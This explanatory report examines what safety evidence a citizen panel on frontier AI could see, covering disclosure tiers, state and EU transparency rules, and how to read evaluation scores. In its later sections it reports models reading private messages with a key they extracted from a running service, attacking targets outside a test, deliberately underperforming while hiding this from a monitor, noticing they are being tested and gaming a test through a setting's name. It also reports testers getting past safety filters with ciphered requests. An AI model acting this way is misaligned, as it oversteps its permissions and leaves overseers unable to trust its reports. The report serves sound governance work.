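# What a citizen panel would need to see to judge frontier AI safety: tiered access to evidence

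## What would a citizen panel on frontier AI decide, and why can it not simply see everything?

A citizen panel on frontier AI is a proposed group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who would hear evidence and then decide, or recommend, how companies may develop and release frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their makers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Political theorists, law scholars and campaigners have proposed such panels since at least 2023. The companies keep much of what they know about their models' dangers to themselves, some of it for good reasons, so a panel would have to judge the models with only part of the evidence.

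The lottery is called sortition, and organisers usually adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and similar traits. Taiwan held an assembly chosen this way in 2024. According to Audrey Tang, the country's founding minister of digital affairs, organisers texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent AI-made advertisements, then chose 447 people who together matched the wider population. They sat at tables of ten, where a participant had to convince the other nine before an idea went any further. One Project's *How to Make AI* likens such assemblies to voluntary juries, which is a useful comparison. In this report, "lay panel" means any group of ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, who hear evidence and then decide or recommend.

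Calls for lay panels start from a complaint about who makes the decisions now. At the end of September 2026 the heads of the frontier AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the companies fund and which will coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that the authority is modeled on the body through which American brokerage firms police themselves, which works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The new authority has no overseer. Austin also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans would back independent safety standards even at the cost of slower development. The poll shows support for independence, but not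 whether people want a panel drawn by lot to provide it.

### What the proposals would have citizens do

The proposals differ considerably in the job they give to citizens, and the job determines how much secrecy matters. At one end, citizens would consider what AI should be for. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) were early advocates of sortition for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore has since sketched a global consultation in three stages: a survey conducted by chatbots, online deliberation, and citizens' assemblies that feed into a worldwide one. Participants would say what they want AI to do for them and what it should never do, which they can decide without seeing confidential files.

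*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) makes a narrower proposal with stronger enforcement. A "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 Americans would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. The Council would choose three constitutions, documents in which a developer sets out the values and rules that should steer a model's behaviour. Submissions could come from AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company could ignore all three chosen constitutions, but it would then lose access to federal contracts that require one of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would vet the briefing material, analyse the submissions and evaluate how models trained under each constitution perform.

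Frazier makes no provision for confidential safety evidence. This hardly matters for choosing a constitution, since Council members could read every candidate in full. But checking whether a model actually behaves as its constitution prescribes requires test results and logs, and the Council would have to rely almost entirely on what CAISI told them.

Under the 2023 student-written plan for an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA), an assembly of 1,170 people, six drawn by lot from each of 195 countries, would meet in person for two weeks to write rules, which would need a two-thirds vote to pass. A committee of 25 would then decide whether companies comply and punish those that do not. Because committee members need expertise, the assembly would confirm nominees rather than draw lots. Companies would have to supply evidence of compliance, perhaps in structured filings that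 the general public could audit. The plan has no rule for evidence that a company cannot safely put in a public filing. It also keeps the citizens chosen by lot away from the evidence, because they write the rules while the experts judge compliance.

In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne proposes several citizen juries working in parallel, including one for "Safety Review", and a further jury to settle conflicts among them. He bases the case for their competence on precedents such as France's climate convention, whose 150 members met over seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. By his count, more than 60% of those proposals have since been put into policy. But his plan would also record every hearing, vote and expert brief in an open ledger, so a Safety Review jury could hear a confidential brief only by publishing it or breaking the rule. Vergne doesn't suggest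 another option.

The most demanding job proposed for a citizen panel comes from the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026). In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, they treat the race between AI companies, and between Washington and Beijing, as a "stag hunt", a game in which every hunter does best if all of them wait for the stag, but each will settle for a hare on losing faith in the others. The stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country could gain by racing on. On this view, the players can slow down without being forced if each is assured that the others will too, which requires verification and a witness they all believe.

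In an early step toward verification, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, an arrangement known as embedded assessment. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators whom the labs engage, and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. They propose as the witness a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both labs and governments.

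This argument raises the secrecy problem in its most acute form. If assembly members only hear the evaluators' conclusions and pass them on, a government that already distrusts the evaluators gains little. If members inspect the records themselves, people from every part of the world, including citizens of rival states, will read the most sensitive files of a handful of companies. The members' diversity would make the assembly a credible witness, but it would also worry security officers.

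Searches of the web, of news since September 2026 and of research papers since mid-2025 found no lay panel with access to nonpublic evidence on frontier AI, so any scheme for giving a panel that access is still a proposal. The closest examples dealt with other questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. Meta's 2022 forum, which Landemore also describes, brought together nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 randomly chosen residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends on how their county government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations. The Citizens' Track on AI, which seeks a place for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, is still campaigning and designing its assemblies.

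### What the evidence consists of

Safety evidence is everything that a developer or an outsider offers to show that a model's risks are acceptable. Its forms differ greatly in how much they reveal. Suppose a company wants to release a model and has to show that it gives no real help to a person trying to make a dangerous virus. The evidence might include the following (the details are invented).

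| Kind of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Log or transcript | The full record of a conversation in which a tester coaxes the model, over forty messages, towards a laboratory protocol. |
| Aggregated result: a total, rate or score without the runs behind it | The model refused 985 of 1,000 dangerous requests. |
| Red-team report: findings of testers who try to defeat the safeguards | Two of ten testers got past the refusals within a day. |
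| Capability report | The model solves laboratory problems about as well as a trained virologist. |
| Safeguards report | A filter screens each answer before it reaches the user, and the report explains how. |
| Compliance review | An outside firm confirms that the company ran every test its own policy requires. |
| Safety case: a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The model is safe enough for public chat because novices who had its help still failed at the hard steps, as the attached trials show. |
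| Attested summary: a summary whose author formally vouches for its accuracy | An evaluator who has read all the logs signs a two-page account of them. |

Several of these already have a few readers. Under Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), capability reports and safeguards reports go to the board of directors, and the company commits to commissioning an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. Companies also share some of the material with regulators and the public, either voluntarily or because disclosure laws require it. A lay panel would be an unusual addition because its members would not have been hired for their discretion or knowledge.

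### Three reasons for withholding it

The word "confidential" covers at least three different worries, and a remedy that suits one can be useless for another.

The most serious obstacle is the information hazard, the risk that true information helps somebody cause harm. The transcript in the virus example might contain a working step towards the virus. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a blog post on which tasks suit assemblies, raises this worry about incidents, because members would need technical detail to diagnose one, and sharing that detail might create new hazards. A promise of confidentiality is weak protection, because even an honest member may leave a page on a train, and nobody can take the knowledge back. The panel seldom needs the dangerous part. To decide whether the model should go on sale, members need to know that it supplied a working step, how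 often, and to how unskilled a tester, but they do not need the chemistry. The remedy is redaction, the removal of a passage before a given reader sees the document, together with a check by somebody who has read the whole document. That person has to judge materiality, meaning whether the hidden passage could change members' conclusion if they saw it.

Evidence about the security of the developer's own systems is best handled by delaying publication until a set date and closely controlling who reads it in the meantime. Suppose a report finds that a company's monitoring misses a certain kind of activity by its AI agents. Publishing the report immediately would show an intruder which activity goes undetected, but redacting the gap would leave the panel with nothing to weigh. Once the company has closed the gap, most of the report is no longer sensitive, which is why people who find flaws in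 software commonly tell the vendor first and publish after the repair. A few details, such as how a company guards the files that make up the model itself, will stay sensitive for as long as those protections are in use.

Commercial secrecy is the weakest of the three grounds for keeping a document from the panel, as opposed to the public. How a company trains its models is worth a great deal to a competitor but almost nothing to an ordinary panel member. Any harm from disclosure would be commercial and would come through particular people, so ordinary legal tools can address it. Panel members can be bound to confidentiality, with penalties for breaches, and anyone who works for a rival or holds its shares can be excluded. Commercial secrecy is also the ground that a company has most reason to stretch. A bad test result is not a trade secret just because it embarrasses the company or moves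 its share price, so somebody other than the developer has to be able to reject a claim of trade secrecy.

One document can raise all three worries. The red-team report in the virus example might quote the dangerous answer, explain which weakness in the filter let it through, and mention in passing how the company trained the filter. Restricting the whole report because of its most sensitive paragraph would keep all of it from the panel. Reviewing it passage by passage is slower, but would leave the panel with most of the text.

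Vetting panelists the way governments usually vet readers of sensitive files would make a randomly selected panel less representative of the population. Clearance tends to exclude people with debts, criminal records or close family abroad, and it will put off others who dislike officials looking into their lives. A worldwide assembly could also hardly agree on whose clearance to accept. Some screening for conflicts of interest is unavoidable, but beyond that, controlling the documents seems better than vetting the panelists.

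### Four disclosure tiers

A disclosure tier specifies which kinds of evidence a particular kind of reader can see. The four tiers below are this report's own illustration, and no company or government has adopted them.

1. The public file is open to everybody. Published safety policies, aggregated results and redacted safety cases belong in it.
2. The confidential panel file goes to members alone, who keep the documents while the panel sits and accept a legal duty not to pass them on. It suits trade secrets and fuller versions of what the public file contains in shortened form.
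3. Supervised reading takes place in a controlled room, with an official present, and members carry no copies out. It suits an unrepaired security gap, or test transcripts with the dangerous lines blacked out.
4. Intermediary only means that no member sees the material. A trusted intermediary, which may be an evaluator, an auditor or an official with access to the full evidence, reads it and reports to the panel.

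At the second and third tiers, panel members can inspect the evidence directly, reading or watching the underlying material themselves. At the fourth tier they depend on others to inspect it for them, and the profession that would do this is still forming. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, who would verify developers' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information", so that the public need not rely on companies' assessments of themselves. Such auditors could serve a lay panel well, but Landemore and Tang's objection to evaluators engaged by the labs would also apply to them if the developer chose them, paid them and set the thresholds they judge by.

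Some documents would move between tiers. The report on the monitoring gap might begin in supervised reading and move to the public file after the repair, while the virus protocol would stay with the intermediary indefinitely. Members would also need an evidence inventory that lists all the relevant evidence, including items they may not see, and gives the reason for each restriction. The inventory would go at least into the confidential panel file, because members who don't know that a document exists cannot ask who has read it or why it is missing.

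## What do developers and laws already release, and to whom?

A lay panel's file would consist mostly of documents that developers already write for customers, regulators or auditors. Three American states now have laws that set a minimum for these documents. California enacted the first, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a heavily rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of the three to make developers hire an outside auditor.

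Only California's law is in force so far. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the Illinois duties begin a year later.

The three texts share whole paragraphs almost word for word. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They focus on catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, because a model helped make a weapon, acted criminally without human oversight, or escaped control. A panel asked how chatbots affect teenagers would find information on the subject in these filings only if a company had volunteered it.

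### What everyone can read

A large developer has to publish a safety framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, protects the model files from theft and responds to incidents. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Panel members could therefore see when a company had loosened a rule and read the company's reasons.

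Developers must also release a transparency report for each new model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. None of the laws specifies how detailed a summary must be. In the virus example, a developer could probably comply by writing that it tested the model for help with biological weapons, that the results fell below its threshold, and that one outside firm was involved. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A panel therefore has some legal assurance that the summary isn't a lie, but little idea of how much it leaves out.

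The report can also come too late for a panel deciding whether the release should happen, because the developer may publish it on the day it releases the model. A model that the company uses only internally needs no transparency report, because the laws count a model as deployed only when a third party can use it.

California lets developers redact information as needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. New York and Illinois allow redactions for the same reasons. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it may also limit the explanation. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

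Nobody has to approve a redaction beforehand. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A citizen who suspects that a company has redacted something embarrassing rather than secret can complain to the attorney general, who would probably need the retained copy to find out. The five-year rule matters mainly because it preserves that evidence for someone with the power to demand it.

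The duty to explain redactions also covers less than an evidence inventory. Readers can learn from it that a passage is missing from a document they have, but not that the company holds a test report it never had to publish.

Some companies go further than the law requires. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 safety policy, which commits the company to public risk reports with few redactions and to private versions for outside reviewers. It also cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which the industry averaged 40 points out of 100. Key parts of the risk report are redacted even for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the paper treats as the best case of cooperative disclosure. Reviewers who have read both versions would have to judge whether the redactions hide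 anything important.

### What only officials receive

State officials receive two further kinds of document in confidence. One is a report of a critical safety incident, such as a death caused by a stolen model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this. The other is a summary of the catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, due every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the developer proposes.

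| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that receives the filings | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
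| May officials pass internal-use summaries to other public bodies? | No provision | Yes, at the office's discretion | No provision |
| First yearly report of anonymised incident totals | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

These confidential filings contain little detail. An Illinois incident report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The internal-use filing is also a summary, written by the developer. Giving a panel everything the state holds would therefore add useful facts, but very little of the underlying evidence.

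Giving a panel even these filings would take some legal work. California, Illinois and New York all exempt them from their public-records laws. California and Illinois also tell officials to restrict internal-use reports to personnel with a specific need to know, and jurors chosen by lot would be unlikely to qualify unless lawmakers said so. New York's wording is looser. Its office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", so a panel with official status might be able to receive them without a new statute, though nobody has tested that reading.

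### The Illinois audit report

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the publication and safety-framework rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires it to send "a copy of the redacted report" to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also says that state officials receive the redacted report, though some commentators say they receive the full one.

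Two other provisions may explain the confusion. The first lets officials ask the developer for access to the report "with redactions" on the permitted grounds, which could be misread as a right to the full text. At most, officials could use it to insist that every redaction rest on one of those grounds. The second exempts "any unredacted version" held by officials from freedom-of-information requests. This protects a full copy if officials obtain one, for example during an investigation, but doesn't require the developer to supply it. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

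New York's original RAISE Act required developers to give two state offices unredacted versions of their safety protocols and to commission a yearly audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The 2026 amendment replaced that text and dropped both requirements.

In the three states, the Illinois auditor is the person most likely to see everything. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The developer may forbid note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read on its premises. These conditions are nearly the same as those of the supervised-reading tier, which suggests that companies could accept them for other readers too. However, an auditor whom the developer picks and pays may not be independent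 enough to stand in for a panel. The audit also covers only whether the company followed the disclosure rules and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

### Europe, and the models that stay inside the company

In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter separates what regulators and the public see more sharply than American laws do. The EU's AI Office receives a full report on each of the most capable models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks, and the company may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. EU officials should therefore know considerably more than officials in California,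 though the European public may know no more than Californians do.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that, under the Code, a company's report to the AI Office must cover how it has used the model, including to develop and evaluate other models. Companies must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on severity. Charnock and colleagues criticize both the Code and SB 53 for not specifying what companies must disclose about models they use internally, even though these models increasingly write code, generate training data and help build their successors. A misaligned model used this way could tamper with safety research long before it reached any customer.

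They propose a list of questions for developers to answer, and think four of them give the most benefit for the least burden:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How far do the internal models' capabilities go beyond those of the public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

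Developers would answer whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. A public report would contain the high-level answers, and regulators and trusted third parties would receive the details.

The questions would suit a lay panel, because an ordinary person can understand what it means for a human to check 5% of the changes instead of 90%. Most of the answers could go into the public file without helping an attacker. The proposal is weaker on who decides what to publish, which Charnock and colleagues would leave to the labs for now. They admit that outsiders without access to the models can hardly verify the answers, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record would expose them later. That is plausible for an outright falsehood, but less so for a vague answer. They also acknowledge that a company that must publish what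 it finds about its own governance may investigate it less thoroughly. This is a decent argument for a confidential panel file, where a company could admit a weakness to people with the authority to act on it without revealing it to competitors.

### Federal tests with unpublished results

Federal testers at CAISI can see material that no state law entitles state officials to see. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests and answers. The testers got past the filters, in some cases by putting requests into cipher, and found "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat the safeguards on many kinds of request. The companies then used the findings to strengthen their filters.

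Charnock and colleagues base this account on what the two companies chose to publish. In late 2026 the government still withheld results from the public. The security reason is that publishing them could help attackers exploit flaws that haven't been fixed, and a detailed report would also show attackers what the government's testers had failed to try.

Critics of this secrecy say it invites suspicion. People who hear only that the government has tested a model cannot tell whether the model did well. They may suspect officials of going easy on a company that supplies the government, or of using a bad result to pressure one that has annoyed the government. Denials won't do much to reassure them if the evidence stays secret.

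Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different information. Security is a reason to withhold the method of attack and any flaw that has not been fixed. It is not obviously a reason to withhold that a test took place, what question it was meant to answer, whether the testers found a serious flaw, or whether the company has fixed it. A panel could do a lot with those four facts. State law supplies only part of the first, by requiring developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 also allows redactions that federal law requires, and it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A panel would need the federal government's agreement to see the rest.

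### Two ladders from the research world

Laws mostly settle what a company must hand over. Two proposals by researchers, neither of them in use, address how much anyone should believe when part of the evidence is missing. Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote theirs for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and want authors to list each claim that a frontier model is safe enough, along with the evidence needed to check it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers a code of conduct for all AI safety research.

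| | Vishwarupe and colleagues | Navaie |
|---|---|---|
| Most open level | T1, public: prompts, code and scoring rules, enough to rerun the test | L0, public: code, data, test method, aggregated results and a summary of known uncertainties |
| Partly closed | T2, controlled: approved reviewers see the material privately; the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | L1, public with redactions: dangerous details removed and the reason logged. L2, controlled access: vetted outsiders receive the sensitive material |
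| Most closed | T3, restricted: not even confidential review is possible; the public learns the claim and why the evidence is withheld | L3, delayed release: the public learns at once that the material exists and why it must wait |
| Who rules on a restriction | The conference's reviewers, then a confidential panel of five to seven unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes | A committee of the lead researcher, an unaffiliated safety reviewer and an outside expert |
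| What less disclosure does to a claim | T1 gives full support, T2 strong but qualified support; T3 allows use as context only | No fixed effect, though a separate rule ties the strength of claims to the evidence |
| When the restriction comes up for review | No set date | On a date or condition that the committee must name |
| How to challenge it | Reviewers can demand a different level | Appeal to a new committee, at least half of it new members |

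The best idea in the NeurIPS scheme is to tie the strength of a developer's claim to how much of its evidence it discloses. A developer that lets nobody outside examine its evidence may still mention the result, but may not use it to argue that a model falls below a danger threshold or is fit for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the invented example of a company reporting that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation in incidents. At T3, that result is background information and cannot justify a release. One objection is that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that readers learn something about a claim when a lab cannot show its evidence even in confidence.

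A panel could borrow this rule, but while a conference can decline to endorse a claim and move on to the next paper, a panel that declines to believe a safety claim must still decide whether to allow the model's release. This problem is worst where the evidence is most dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues say, for example, that live tests of whether a model helps people build weapons may be too hazardous even for confidential review. Under their rule, there might be no evidence that could support the claim a panel most needs to settle.

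Navaie's ladder better holds people to account for withholding evidence. Before withholding anything, the committee must record who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when to review the decision. A public log then names the members who signed, the kinds of material withheld and the review date. This log is closer to an evidence inventory than anything in the state laws. One weakness is that the lead researcher sits on the committee that decides whether to withhold the researcher's own evidence. The four levels also do not form a single scale, because L2 concerns who can see something now and L3 concerns when people will see it.

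Neither scheme gives a lay decision-maker a role. In both, experts read the restricted material and then tell other researchers that the evidence was adequate or that the secrecy was justified. Navaie comes closest to meeting a panel's needs by asking authors to explain when decision-makers can rely on a claim and what should make them reconsider. But nobody has to put that guidance into plain language, and a reader cannot call in the reviewers to question them. Navaie also requires authors to report failures, whereas Vishwarupe and colleagues' inventory lists the claims that authors have decided to make, so it need not include an awkward test that supports no claim. Neither scheme tells a non-expert what to do when the reviewers disagree, or when the hidden evidence would decide the question.

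## What can a panel learn from aggregated evaluation results?

Most of the evidence in a panel's public file would be totals, rates and scores. These rarely contain anything dangerous, and a member with no training can read and remember a figure like "63%". But testers make several choices to produce such a figure, and a single choice can determine whether a model appears to beat human experts.

### How a test becomes a score

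Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a report released with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released that September, and one of its biology tests is short enough to follow from start to finish.

The test concerns the risk that a novice could use the model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI thinks the novice's main obstacle is lacking practical laboratory skill, much of it tacit knowledge that people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. So it worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, on 60 multiple-choice questions that should stump anyone without that experience. The questions are unpublished, so Astra is unlikely to have been trained on them.

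Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63.33%). It refused some questions or gave deliberately incomplete answers. Because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. That score was 90.00%, or 54 of the 60, which implies that Astra refused 16 questions and got six wrong.

OpenAI compared both scores with a threshold of 80%, or 48 correct answers, which it took from human experts. Astra falls short with a score of 38 and passes with 54. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, excludes refusals from its scores. Scored that way, Astra would get 38 of 44, or 86%.

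The better rule depends on what the panel wants to know. A panel asking what Astra could teach someone who got past its refusals should use the 90% figure, as OpenAI did. The 63% figure better reflects what an ordinary user would get from Astra, because a refusal gives that user no help.

OpenAI ran four tests of this kind to decide whether Astra needs the safeguards it reserves for "High" capability in biology.

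| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80%, the experts' consensus | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.44% | 63.46% |

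Astra passed three of the four thresholds after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. As a precaution, OpenAI treats it as High. The treatment of refusals changes the outcome only on the tacit knowledge test.

The thresholds are less precise than the decimal places they are given to, because the 80th percentile of 12 scientists depends on how two or three people did on the day. The scores also have a margin of error. If the 60 tacit knowledge questions are a fair sample of all such questions, 54 correct answers are compatible with a true rate between about 80% and 95%, so even the higher score only just clears the threshold.

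Expert performance is also different from a level of risk that somebody has agreed to accept, which companies seldom state. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and their policies often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A panel could therefore learn from a score that a model outperformed experts, but not how much risk the company thinks that adds or how much would be too much.

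### What the total leaves out

Two models with the same score can fail in very different ways. Astra's six wrong answers might matter a great deal if they all concerned one essential stage of making a weapon, but they would matter little if they were scattered.

OpenAI's largest test of Astra's conduct has the same problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the last step in a simulated workspace. An AI monitor rated every attempt from 0 to 4 for misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and Sol received 73. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Flags at severity 1 and 2 also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. But these totals don't show that Astra searched for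 passwords and access keys more often than Sol did.

OpenAI also describes four of Astra's serious cases. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A panel member can judge this behavior without any statistics.

Members would also need to know how hard the testers tried, since a low score can come from a weak model or from weak testing. OpenAI calls its capability scores a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more. A refusal rate would also be of little use to a panel without the variant tested and the date. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the next model in the line, which SecureBio examined with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. In a test of whether the model would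 help people evade biological screening, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout.

Some models also notice that they are in a test and may behave better because of it. In the simulation of employees' tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of noticing in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of its Astra samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

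A model could also score badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, but nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, and the experiment is not evidence that it deliberately underperformed on the biology tests. But a 16-point drop would have taken its unadjusted score on unpublished protocols from well above the threshold to below it.

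High scores can also overstate a model's ability. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw in question and broke in using a different one it remembered. OpenAI also retired a protein test after reading transcripts and finding that some early versions of the model had inferred from the phrase "single_true" in a setting's name that exactly one of the five candidates was right.

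A panel also needs to know whether a company has published all its runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Companies also make honest mistakes. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly.

### What zero failures can prove

Even if a company reports no failures in testing, the model's true failure rate could be above zero. Suppose testers try 300 times to get a model to do something dangerous, and it never does. If the true failure rate were 1%, each run would have a 99% chance of passing, and the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. By convention, statisticians would treat a failure rate above 1% as implausible here, because it would produce 300 passes in a row less than 5% of the time.

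If p is the failure rate and n the number of runs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/n once n is more than about 30, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 runs and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The real rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to show it. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

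In OpenAI's simulation, neither model received a flag at severity 4, the level for actions that form part of a larger misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 55 such actions per million tasks. This bound holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the model.

Runs can easily fail to be independent. If the 300 runs were ten prompts repeated 30 times each, and the model always responded to a given prompt in the same way, the testers would have only ten independent results, and the upper bound would be about 26%.

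A change in test conditions can distort aggregated results even more. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into someone else's open-source project. When the institute reworded the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did this in only 2 of 500 runs.

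Now suppose the institute had used only the clearer wording and stopped at 300 runs. At a rate of 2 in 500, Astra would have had about a 30% chance of a clean record. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 1%, while slightly vaguer instructions produced a rate twelve times as high. The arithmetic would have been correct, and a panel that took the bound to cover ordinary use would still have been badly wrong. (The institute could not tell how far Astra attacked because it had guessed that the targets were fake, so the rate in real use might be lower.)

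In a similar test, OpenAI planted vulnerable services near very hard hacking problems to see whether a model would attack them as a shortcut. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, and the institute's 60 attacks support that warning.

Attackers break the rule in another way, because they choose their requests and can keep trying. If a safeguard fails at random 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 separate attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

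### What should accompany a number

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed checklist for such results in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and drew up 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a company could meet all of them and still have run a poor test, although readers would be more likely to notice.

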